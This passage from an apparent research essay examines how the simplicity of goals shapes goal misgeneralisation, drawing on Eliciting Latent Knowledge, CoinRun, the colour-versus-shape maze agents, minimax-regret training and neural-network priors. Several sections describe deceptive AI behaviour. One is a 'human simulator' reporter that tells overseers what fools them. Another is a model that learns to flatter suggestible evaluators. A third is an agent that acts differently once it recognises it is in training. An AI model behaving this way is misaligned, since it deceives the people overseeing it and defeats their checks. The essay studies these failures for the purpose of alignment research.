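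It is less obvious that a model will have a single concept of what people would want if they understood all the consequences. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a model which shares human preferences needs to learn "the actual truth of human preferences, which are very complicated". A world model only has to predict text or ratings, for which it needs an accurate idea of what people say, choose and approve of. It may manage this without the single concept, which it would then have to build from others, and nobody can say in advance how much complexity that would add. It would already have a concept of human approval. The two concepts agree wherever people judge well, so training on those judgements fits both.

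### A reporter with two ways to be right

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study a similar choice in a setting that avoids hard questions about values. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show under a given plan, and the AI carries out plans whose forecasts look good to people. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The forecast video would look fine, but to get it right, the predictor must have used information about the fake or the tampering that the video doesn't show.

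To get at this knowledge, Christiano and colleagues want to add a *reporter*, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on scenes that are simple enough for them to be sure of the answers. Two very different reporters would get all of these right:

- The *direct translator* works out what the predictor's internal variables imply about the diamond and puts the result into human terms.
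- The *human simulator* takes the forecast video and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

If a theft fools the people watching, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there. The translator is the intended objective and the simulator is the proxy. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the simulator fits those answers better than the translator does, because it copies the mistakes.

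Friedl and colleagues use *evaluation simulator* as a more general name for the human simulator. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal under the training objective in all situations is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, their lemma about ambiguous goals applies, and training may still produce the simulator. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address what most concerns Christiano and colleagues, namely which reporter is simpler when the variables differ.

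### How far apart the concepts lie

Christiano and colleagues suppose that people and the predictor both reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator then needs only a short loop that searches the points for the diamond and checks which of the person's options covers that spot. The simulator needs the person's entire net and a way of reasoning with it, so the translator looks much simpler.

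If the predictor represents the world as molecules instead of solid objects, then as atoms, then as fields, each step adds a layer between its variables and the human concept of a diamond. The translator then needs a longer definition, even though the question about the diamond and its correct answer stay the same. The simulator's definition doesn't change, because the simulator needs only the video and the plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator takes 1,000,000 bits and the translator takes 100,000 bits plus 300,000 for each layer. The translator is shorter with two layers, the lengths are equal with three, and the simulator is shorter with four.

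Carlsmith's pointer argument assumes that the model already has a concept of honesty, so it covers the case with no layers. Christiano and colleagues call the other cases *ontology mismatch*. They doubt that an AI would do all its reasoning in terms of fundamental physics, and they worry more about messy mismatches that don't divide into layers. People could recognise some of the internal structures and computations in the language models of 2021, but there were many they couldn't recognise.

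The simulator might grow along with the predictor. The extra computing power used for a larger predictor could also run AI assistants that teach the human judges more, and the simulator would then have to imitate better-informed people. Christiano and colleagues allow for such assistants, but answer that training a network may find useful patterns with far less computation than any process that has to explain them to people, so the gap between the two sets of concepts could still widen.

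### Penalties for the wrong reporter

If both reporters give the same answers in training, designers can try to favour the one they want with a *regulariser*, a training penalty on some feature of the reporter other than its answers. Christiano and colleagues proposed several regularisers and found a counterexample to each. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, later ran a competition for more ideas, and the last row of the table below comes from its *ELK prize results*.

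| What the penalty discourages | Why it should favour the translator | How the simulator can still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The translator defines human concepts but doesn't need the whole human model | With a large enough predictor, the definitions outgrow the human model |
| Long computation | The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made | The training questions may need only easy inferences in the human model |
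| Relying on the predictor's last steps | The predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it works out the video | It may become clear what people will believe before it becomes clear what is true |
| Working with many predictors | A translator for one predictor gives nonsense with another | The simulator can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense with any other |
| Inconsistent answers across situations | True answers fit together | The simulator can aim for answers that look consistent to human checkers |
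| Answers that vary too little | The translator's answers should depend more on the predictor's state | The simulator can use that state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the video |

Christiano and colleagues found penalizing long computation much more promising than penalizing complexity, because the translator's advantage might grow with the predictor. To benefit from that advantage, designers would need training questions that are hard for the simulator but easy for the translator. Asking about an encrypted message, for example, wouldn't help, because it may be too hard for both.

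To escape the penalty for working with many predictors, the simulator has to store a description of the predictor. That description can be short even if the predictor is large. For example, a physics simulation can contain a huge number of atoms that all obey a few short laws. Such a predictor has enough variables to make translation complicated, but its description is short enough to keep the check simple.

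Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails. The table therefore shows only that none of these measures ranks the translator first for every possible predictor, not that training usually produces simulators. In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance of finding a method that works in the worst case.

### Tests with language models

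In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) describe earlier experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's flawed labels. The strong model avoided some of the weaker model's errors but not all, and it did better if it had first been trained on unlabelled data related to the task. Harris and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can correct the errors in its labels if its existing concepts make the truth simpler to represent than the errors. This result would be expected if the translator's complexity depends on the model's concepts, but the extra training may simply have made the model better at the task.

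Some studies have found signals inside language models that predict whether a statement is true even when the model's text is misleading. A reporter that translates the model's knowledge into answers would need such signals, but their existence doesn't show whether a reporter trained on human answers would use them.

Harris and colleagues tested whether describing the evaluator in each training prompt lets a model learn from flawed evaluators and then behave as a better one would want. They did not build a reporter that reads a predictor's internal state. In one experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. It was even-handed on 64.8 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained without labels and 82.0 per cent for the original model, which had never seen the slanted data.

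The other experiment was about flattery. A model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one, where s was the evaluator's suggestibility. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The test then described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all. Models trained with s stated in the prompt accepted 21.6 per cent of the wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 per cent for models trained without it.

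This task is much easier than the diamond problem. Whenever s was below 1, the model already earned more reward in training by rejecting wrong answers, so the test required it only to continue a trend it had seen. Anyone can check a one-digit sum, whereas the diamond problem concerns facts that the evaluators can't check. The average also combines different outcomes from the nine models that Harris and colleagues trained, which differed only in their random seed. Six learned to respond strongly to the description of the evaluator, and three went on accepting wrong answers much as the original model had. All nine started from the same pretrained model and therefore had the same concepts. How simple a goal is in those concepts can't by itself explain which behaviour each model learned.

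## Game-playing agents: coins, corners and colours

Researchers can train hundreds of small game-playing agents from scratch, changing one thing at a time, and see which goal each agent pursues. When an agent pursues the wrong goal, people often say that it learned a simplified version of the intended objective. They usually mean that the learned goal depends on fewer features, but the number of features depends on how one describes the world.

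### Fewer features, but in which basis?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth describes the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters. True utility depends on all of these features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. In his smallest example, the features are happiness (x₁) and beauty (x₂). True utility is x₁ + x₂, but the proxy is just x₁ because beauty is hard to measure.

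Now describe the same states by the total, y₁ = x₁ + x₂, and the difference, y₂ = x₁ − x₂. This loses no information, because x₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/2 and x₂ = (y₁ − y₂)/2. But the proxy no longer looks like the simplified version:

| | In terms of x₁ and x₂ | In terms of y₁ and y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| True utility | x₁ + x₂ | y₁ |
| Proxy | x₁ | (y₁ + y₂)/2 |

True utility now needs one feature and the proxy needs two. A third choice, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁, makes each goal a single feature. The number of features a goal needs therefore depends on the *feature basis*, the set of elementary features from which a system builds its goals. These features are also ordinary quantities, unlike grue. A company with two shops might record their total takings and the difference between them, and a manager would then have to calculate the first shop's takings.

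Neth mentions two other kinds of proxy. One uses the same features as true utility in a simpler formula, such as x₁ + x₂ in place of 2x₁ + 3x₂ when nobody knows the weights. Here too, changing the units reverses which formula is simpler. If u₁ = 2x₁ and u₂ = 3x₂, true utility is u₁ + u₂ and the proxy is u₁/2 + u₂/3. The other kind uses different features that happen to be correlated with the ones people care about. "Go to the right-hand end" is closest to this kind. If each goal depends on one feature, the goals are equally simple by a count of features.

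There can still be a good reason to prefer one basis. Neth discusses a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which each feature has a lowest possible value and raising it uses limited resources. If an optimiser converges on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest value. Suppose that true utility is the sum of happiness (x₁) and beauty (x₂), that neither can fall below 0, and that limited resources restrict them to 2^x₁ + 2^x₂ ≤ 20. Maximising happiness alone leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, even if the world started with 3 units of each, so true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25.

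The optimiser reaches the same state in either notation, but the theorem's conditions don't hold for y₁ and y₂, because increasing the difference doesn't always require more resources. With the total held fixed, raising the difference from −1 to 0 requires fewer. Facts about resources therefore favour x₁ and x₂ here. They explain why maximising this proxy does harm, but not why a learner would acquire it. Neth bases the choice of omitted features on what people can measure, and compares the difficulty of choosing a utility function to Goodman's problem of choosing basic predicates.

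### The coin that moved

The coin agent played a version of CoinRun, a platform game, that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) adapted for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. An agent saw only pixels, started at the left, and earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

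Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels. A policy that picked at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with one that could not see the coin and found that theirs missed it somewhat less often, so the coin may have had a little influence on their behaviour.

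When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it, and more randomisation strengthened the effect. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to pursue coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues say only that going right appears to have been easier for the agent to learn, not that it was the simpler goal. They suggest that proxies in general may use simpler features, or features the learner is biased towards, or may provide reward more often. They didn't measure the simplicity of either goal, and one of their other experiments makes it doubtful that there was a single simplest proxy.

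Langosco and colleagues' agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose actions and a *critic* that predicted future reward, and both used features from the same visual network. The researchers made the end wall passable to see what each part had learned. The actor kept moving right through the wall all 114 times it got there, so its goal was better described as "move right" than as "get to the wall". But the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, and hardly changed when a coin was in view. The two parts had learned different proxies from the same levels and visual features, plausibly because they had different outputs. Moving right is one of the actions an actor can choose, whereas a critic has to turn a picture into a number, and a tall wall is a useful thing to look for. If so, how easy a proxy is to learn depends on the output as well as the input.

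In another game from Langosco and colleagues, an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. They trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys and tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. "Collect keys" is no shorter than "open chests", but the agent needs a key to open a chest, and when keys are scarce, collecting them all is a good strategy. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned this proxy partly because it had more opportunities to pursue it. That would explain why the agent learned the proxy first, without implying that the proxy is simpler.

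### A yellow line in the red channel

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. A natural conclusion is that colour is a simpler feature than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the game in this test shrinks its pictures before the agent sees them, which made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible and trained more than 1,000 agents in groups of at least 100. The agents in each group differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and training levels. Most of those trained on a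 yellow line still chose a yellow gem over a red line. When the line was green instead of red, many chose the line, but others still chose the gem.

The explanation they propose is that the agents never saw yellow as such. A computer image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can find a yellow line by looking for anything bright in the red grid, or in the green one. Against a black background, this would have the following effects:

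| What the agent looks for | Yellow gem or red line | Yellow gem or green line |
|---|---|---|
| Bright things in the red channel | It sees both, and the line has the familiar shape | It sees only the gem |
| Bright things in the green channel | It sees only the gem | It sees both, and the line has the familiar shape |

An agent that relies on the green channel would seem to care about colour in the first test and shape in the second, even though its goal is the same in both.

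To check this, they trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and let them choose between a red line and a green one. Roughly as many chose red as green, and many had no strong preference. The agents that chose the green line also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. This relationship accounted for 56 per cent of the variation between agents, which is substantial but leaves room for other causes. The explanation also predicts that agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one channel, should choose a yellow line over a red gem, because both are equally bright in that channel and only the line has the right shape. Instead, they split about evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek can't explain why.

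The red and green channels are a practical version of x₁ and x₂. The yellow line is bright in both, but an agent needs only one to find it. If the images instead recorded the sum and difference of red and green, bright yellow would be strong in the sum and zero in the difference, while pure red would show up in both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the objects and backgrounds but kept the red, green and blue encoding, so their experiments don't show what agents would learn from recoded images. They do show that the original agent's choice of the yellow gem is weak evidence that colour is simpler than shape, because a single channel was easy to use in this encoding and the random seed helped determine which channel an agent used.

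Of 512 agents trained with different seeds to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who had trained only that agent would have drawn quite different conclusions about which goals are simple.

### When shape beats colour

A newer study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), found the opposite. Brown and Young trained agents to find objects such as a red cross or a blue ring in small mazes. Their main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 with one goal and 96 with two in succession. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen. The choices were surprisingly orderly. Using a single score per object for each agent, they could predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs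 held back for checking, excluding near-ties.

Agents generally preferred shape to colour, but how strongly depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black was the weakest feature, which makes sense because the maze walls were also black. So neither colour nor shape was consistently preferred, even for one kind of network in one kind of maze.

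Brown and Young fitted a model that gives each feature a *salience*, roughly the speed at which an agent comes to value it. The fitted values are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. If one ignores the small interactions between features, an agent trained on a red cross should get about two thirds of the object's value from its shape (8.9 out of 13.4), and one trained on a red diamond only about 44 per cent (3.5 out of 8). The model also estimates how similar any two features are for the network. This is close to the innate sense of similarity that Quine attributed to people, except that researchers can measure it by training more agents. The estimates are specific to this network and these pictures, because Brown and Young used a single convolutional architecture, and architecture affects which features a network learns easily.

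The order in which an agent meets its goals also matters. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross values crosses much less than one trained only on a red cross. Pursuing red things already leads it to the new goal, so it has little reason to learn about the shape. Both agents finish training on the same object, and neither "red" nor "cross" is a longer description for one agent than for the other. If red has become simpler for the first agent, then simplicity depends on an agent's history, much as entrenchment does.

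The goals an agent had learned before mattered much more than the order in which it had learned them. Across the full set of 298 agents, which includes some trained with distracting objects, the model predicted the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of the clear-cut cases. A version that ignored the order of the goals was right in 87.1 per cent, and one that ignored all but the last goal was right in 77.3 per cent. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that having so many similar agents partly makes up for this, but given the results on colour channels, it would be good to see repeats.

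### Searching for the levels where the goals differ

Designers may not need to know which goal is simpler if they can find situations in which the proxy fails. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study how to find such situations. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still earn less true reward than it could have, and *C-distinguishing* if the shortfall could be more than C. In one of their games, a mouse has to reach cheese that is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy is to go to that corner. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

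Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. It assumes that rewards run from 0 to 1, that training may stop at any policy within ε of the best average, and that pursuing the proxy loses no reward outside the C-distinguishing levels. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. If α ≤ ε, training might return a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best true reward there by more than βC. This is because ignoring the cheese loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, and so at most α on average, which is within ε. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, training might return a mouse that always runs to the corner. If every deployment level is distinguishing and C is 0.5, that mouse falls more than 0.5 short of the best average reward.

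The second theorem is about training against an adversary who chooses the levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best policy's reward, is highest. Training aims to minimise the worst expected regret, an objective called *minimax expected regret*. Any policy within ε of the minimum falls short of the best reward by at most ε in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels. The minimum is zero because a policy that can see the whole level could in principle have no regret on any level. A policy within ε of it therefore has an expected regret of at most ε on every level, and so at most ε on average.

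Neither theorem depends on which goal is simpler. If the designers wanted the mouse to go to the corner and the cheese were the proxy, both theorems would hold with the roles reversed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they study whether misgeneralisation is possible "rather than modeling inductive bias".

Their experiments broadly support the theorems. With ordinary training, the mouse kept running to the corner unless at least about 10 per cent of the training levels were distinguishing. In a second game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was to reach the dish, about 1 per cent was enough. All the regret-based methods they tried worked at 1 per cent in the corner game. The best one could edit levels and had access to the highest possible reward for each. It worked in all three of their games even when only 1 training level in 100,000 was distinguishing to begin with.

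The methods did less well when they had to estimate regret. In a game with keys and chests, the most flexible adversary estimated the highest possible reward from the best result so far. This estimate was often too low, and training with that adversary did worse than ordinary training. An adversary also can't use distinguishing levels more often if none ever come up, unless its edits can create them.

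The two thresholds measure how much contrary evidence a particular training process needs, which is not a property of the goals alone. The corner took ten times as many distinguishing levels to overcome as the dish, but this doesn't establish that the corner is the simpler goal, because the thresholds also depend on how much reward the proxy loses and how long training lasts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training for much longer made ordinary agents slightly more robust in the dish game.

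We can infer even less about which goal was simpler from an agent's success on distinguishing levels. For the earlier learner that treated rewards as 99 per cent reliable, each level with a moved coin provided about 6.6 bits of evidence for the coin. If the coin is moved in 2 per cent of CoinRun's 100,000 levels, those 2,000 levels provide enough evidence to overcome an initial bias of about 13,000 bits towards going right. Neural networks don't update their odds in this way, but the calculation shows why varied levels could produce an agent that fetches the coin whether going right was far simpler than fetching the coin, slightly simpler, or more complicated.

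Armstrong and colleagues resolved the ambiguity without any rewards from the new levels. They used ACE, a proprietary algorithm that some of them developed at the company Aligned AI. It compared the training data with unlabelled pictures of levels where the coin had moved, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at a typical picture for each. An agent trained on the chosen reward collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, and one that maximised the average of the two candidates collected it in 65.42 per cent. The person's choice supplied one bit of information about what the designers wanted, which was enough to select a reward function regardless of which was simpler.

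Fleaving the coin is harder to deal with, because moving the coin in training doesn't separate fleaving from fetching. The minimax theorem doesn't cover this case either, since it treats a policy as a fixed rule that depends only on the level and the current state. An agent that fleaves may act differently in two otherwise identical levels if only one is used for training. If the agent recognises training by some visible sign, designers can treat that sign as part of the level and let the adversary remove it while they continue to reward the agent. They can do this only for signs they have thought of or that the adversary can change.

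## How architecture and training data set the cost of a feature

To predict which goal an agent will learn, we need to know how complex each candidate is for its network. One way to estimate this is to give an untrained network random weights many times and count how often each behaviour appears. This method uses a real network, unlike the count of random bits on an imagined tape, and engineers can change the network's architecture and count again.

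### Networks with random weights

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which *Boolean function* it computed each time. A Boolean function takes a list of zeros and ones and returns a single zero or one. The network was *fully connected*, meaning each unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before. It had seven inputs, so there are 128 possible lists, and writing a function's answers in a fixed order gives a string of 128 bits. There are 2^128 such strings, or about 3 × 10^38, one for each function.

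They measured the complexity of each string with the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm, which reads a string from left to right and builds a dictionary of the chunks it has not met before. A repetitive string needs only a small dictionary. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity K rose:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. This is not simplicity in Carlsmith's trivial sense, because the compression algorithm has nothing to do with the network and the relationship could have failed to appear.

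The strength of the bias towards simple functions depended on the *activation function*, the fixed rule that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. ReLU, the most familiar one, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the others unchanged. With ReLU, the bias hardly changed when the random weights got larger. With tanh, which squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1, larger weights weakened the bias.

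The strength of the simplicity bias matters because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute something simple as something complex. If each instead has a probability proportional to 2^(−K/2), a function of complexity 20 is 2^40 times as probable as one of complexity 100. But there are 2^80 times as many functions of complexity 100, so as a group they are 2^40 times as probable. Mingard and colleagues found something close to the 2^(−K) pattern in tanh networks with small weights. With large weights, complex functions were more probable as a group, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average one.

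They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training examples perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the other inputs. The networks with the strong bias did much better than those with the weak one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. The random networks whose functions fit the examples were enough to predict, to a first approximation, how complex the functions found by training would be. So in these small networks, most of the preference for simple functions was there before training.

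Which functions a network will probably compute also depends on how its inputs are encoded. Consider two functions of seven bits, one that copies the seventh bit and another, called parity, that returns 1 if the number of ones is odd. Copying is easy for an ordinary network and parity is notoriously hard, although a programmer can write either in one line. Suppose we keep the first six bits and replace the seventh with the parity of all seven. The old parity function now just copies the seventh bit, and the old copying function is now the parity of the new seven bits. A network that receives the new bits will therefore favour the old parity function, which it would hardly ever have computed from the original bits. The same arithmetic turned fetching into fleaving, but that example involved a speaker instead of a network.

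Sterkenburg finds this experiment interesting, but he objects to treating the network's prior as a stand-in for "the" universal simplicity prior. The experiment shows that certain networks, under certain conditions, have a bias resembling the one built into a popular compression algorithm. He thinks this result can only be a starting point for asking which kinds of data the bias suits.

### Changing the parts

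Researchers can test how much the bias depends on particular parts of a network by replacing them. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) had already done this for functions with continuous inputs. They gave random weights to networks with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and computed the output at every point of a 64-by-64 grid. The 4,096 outputs form a greyscale picture of the function, with smooth shading where the output changes slowly as the inputs change and speckle where it changes abruptly.

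They scored each picture in three ways:

- **Frequency.** Any such picture is a sum of waves. The score is the average frequency of the waves, weighted by how strong each one is.
- **Polynomial order.** The picture is also approximately a sum of standard polynomials. The score is their average order, weighted in the same way.
- **Compressibility.** Rounding the outputs to ten levels and reading them off in sequence gives a string. The score is the size of its Lempel-Ziv dictionary.

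ReLU networks produced simple pictures almost without exception, whatever their depth and however large their weights. Other designs behaved quite differently:

| Part of the network | What it does | Effect on random functions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | sets negative sums to zero | simple at any depth and weight size |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian activation | bends every sum into a curve | more complex with depth and larger weights |
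| Residual connection | adds a layer's input to its output | much simpler |
| Layer normalisation | rescales a layer's values to a standard spread | removes the effect of weight size |
| Multiplicative interaction | multiplies internal values together | more complex |
| Width | adds units to each layer | none |

Teney and colleagues also built a network out of sine waves, with no preference for any frequency. It could be trained in the usual way and fitted its training data perfectly, but its output between the training points looked like noise. So a network doesn't have to favour simple functions, though it seems to need some bias of this kind to be useful.

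The researchers compare a network's weights to coordinates, which helps explain these results. If someone picks random points in a disc by choosing horizontal and vertical positions evenly, a quarter of the points land within half a radius of the centre, because that region has a quarter of the disc's area. If they choose an angle and a distance from the centre evenly, half of the points land there. An architecture is likewise a coordinate system for functions, so "random weights" favour different functions in different architectures. Bertrand's paradox about random chords involves the same problem, but with a network, an engineer has chosen the coordinate system.

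The choice of activation function also affects what trained networks learn. In one task, a network received a list of whole numbers and had to judge whether their sum left a small or large remainder when divided by a fixed number M. The smaller M is, the more often the right answer flips as the sum grows. A ReLU network learned the version with M = 10. With M = 7 and M = 4, it could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after the researchers tuned a multiplier that controls how sharply the function bends.

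Another task tested whether networks learned a proxy or the intended objective. Each picture showed a handwritten digit next to a strip of uniform brightness, which served as its "colour", and the network had to output a number that rose with both. The colour was random in 3 per cent of the training pictures, and in the rest either feature alone gave nearly the right answer. With a small multiplier, networks learned the colour more easily. Their accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate multiplier and fell beyond it. Only the multiplier and the type of activation function varied, not the training pictures or the two candidate rules.

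Large language models contain many of the same parts. An untrained copy of GPT-2, an early language model, tends to produce repetitive text, and Teney and colleagues could make its output more or less repetitive by changing the activation function. Such biases don't always help a model learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares simple networks with transformers, the architecture behind GPT-2, on noisy parity problems. It cites work showing that the bias in transformers is strong enough for researchers to construct noisy data from which transformers fail to learn.

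The clearest reversal comes from a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which used a computer search to find new activation functions instead of choosing among known ones. An inner loop trained a network with a given activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve the next network's performance on separate examples. One test used collages of two tiles, a handwritten digit and a small photograph. In training, either tile was enough to give the right label. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, and it did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then searched for one activation function that would favour the digit and another that would favour the photograph. Replacing ReLU with either function shifted what the network learned towards the intended tile.

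This is close to a working version of the machines U and V, which ranked the same two goals in opposite orders, but the reversal was only partial. Networks with the photograph-friendly activation function still did worse on photographs than networks trained on unambiguous ones, and with enough further training they came to rely mainly on the digit. The researchers searched for this function using examples in which only the photograph predicted the label, so their preference was built into it, much as the coin's codeword was built into V.

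The view that ReLU is natural and the alternatives are contrived has some support in image classification. There, the search ended up with functions that work about as well as ReLU, and when it started from ReLU, it found a close variant that engineers already use. Teney and colleagues attribute this to researchers having arrived at ReLU by trial and error, largely while working on images. For arithmetic with remainders, the search found wave-shaped functions with which networks learned about ten times as fast. Engineers kept ReLU because it suited images, which closely resembles entrenchment.

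### Why three measures agree

The three scores in *Neural Redshift*, which are based on waves, polynomials and a compression algorithm, correlated closely across random networks. Simplicity realists can take this as evidence for their view, since the three methods seem different enough for their agreement to need explaining.

But all three measures are computed on the same grid. A picture that is black on the left and white on the right consists mostly of slow waves and low-order polynomials, and it compresses well. Shuffling the 4,096 grid points according to a fixed list turns the picture into speckle and raises all three scores. Someone who had used the shuffled grid from the start would see the speckled function as a clean half-and-half picture, and all three measures would give it low scores. Teney and colleagues checked whether the order in which the points are read affects the compression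 score, and found very little difference between snake, zigzag and spiral paths. But these paths all move mostly between neighbouring points, so they preserve much of the grid's neighbourhood structure, which the shuffle destroys.

The measures, then, all assume that a function is simple when nearby inputs get similar outputs, with "nearby" defined by the coordinates in which someone recorded the inputs. A realist can reply that these coordinates aren't arbitrary, because positions and brightnesses are physical quantities, many things in nature vary smoothly with them, and nobody has a use for the shuffled grid. I think this is the best reply, but it is Lewis's or Gärdenfors's position about privileged properties, and the measures' agreement no longer supports it.

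The agreement also has limits. A chequerboard with squares one grid point wide has the highest frequency the grid allows, yet a short loop can print it and it compresses to a very small size. Random networks almost never compute chequerboards, so a correlation across random networks hardly tests such cases. Rules about odd and even numbers, or about remainders, also combine high frequency with a short description.

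The measures can also disagree in larger models on ordinary pictures. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied CLIP models, which match images with descriptions. They smoothed the models' activation functions in several steps, which should strengthen the bias towards simple functions. In one model, an established score based on how much the output fluctuates as one image blends into another stayed between 0.31 and 0.32, while their own score, which compares the model's sensitivity to coarse and to fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. Their score also rose overall in a second model, but dipped partway through.

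Chang and colleagues conclude that their score is more informative. Another reading is that the two scores measure different things. *Neural Redshift* warns against confusing the fineness of detail within a picture with how abruptly a function changes from one picture to the next, although both are called frequency. Neither kind of frequency captures everything about a network's bias. When Teney and colleagues trained networks on photographs of house numbers, some networks had the same complexity score but different accuracy, so something other than complexity must have made the difference. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) still leaves describing these biases more precisely than "simplicity" to future work, and notes that people mostly match architectures to datasets by trial and error.

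### The price of a feature in bits

If no general measure will do, one can define simplicity for a single learner and see whether it predicts what that learner does. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, take this approach. They treat learning as a problem of sending a message in as few bits as possible. Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have a set of pictures, but only the sender knows the labels. The sender could transmit a model that predicts labels from pictures and then whatever is needed to correct its predictions. The total cost has two parts:

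total bits = (bits to describe the model) + N × (average bits per label, given the model),

where N is the number of examples. A label to which the model gives a probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin toss costs 1 bit.

The second part is easy to measure on test data. The first is harder, because a network's weights take up far more space than what it has learned. Marty and colleagues get around this with *prequential coding*, which never sends the model at all:

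1. The sender and receiver agree on a learning algorithm, including the architecture, the starting weights and the training method.
2. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's prediction, and the receiver decodes it.
3. Both train the network on that label. They now have identical networks again.
4. The sender encodes the next label with the improved network, both retrain, and so on to the end.

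The receiver finishes with all the labels and can train the final network from them at no extra cost. The message has therefore conveyed the labels and the model together. To find the model's share, one subtracts what the labels would have cost if the final network had been available from the beginning:

model bits ≈ sum over all examples of (cost under the network at that point − cost under the final network).

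For example, suppose that the first 100 labels cost 1 bit each, the next 100 cost 0.4 bits, and every later one costs 0.1 bits, which is as good as the network gets. The excess is 100 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.3, so the model takes 120 bits to describe. On a graph of cost against examples, this is the area between the learning curve and its final level. A model is simple in this sense if the learner needs few examples to acquire it. (Retraining after every label would take far too long, so in practice the researchers retrain only at certain dataset sizes, spaced further and further apart.)

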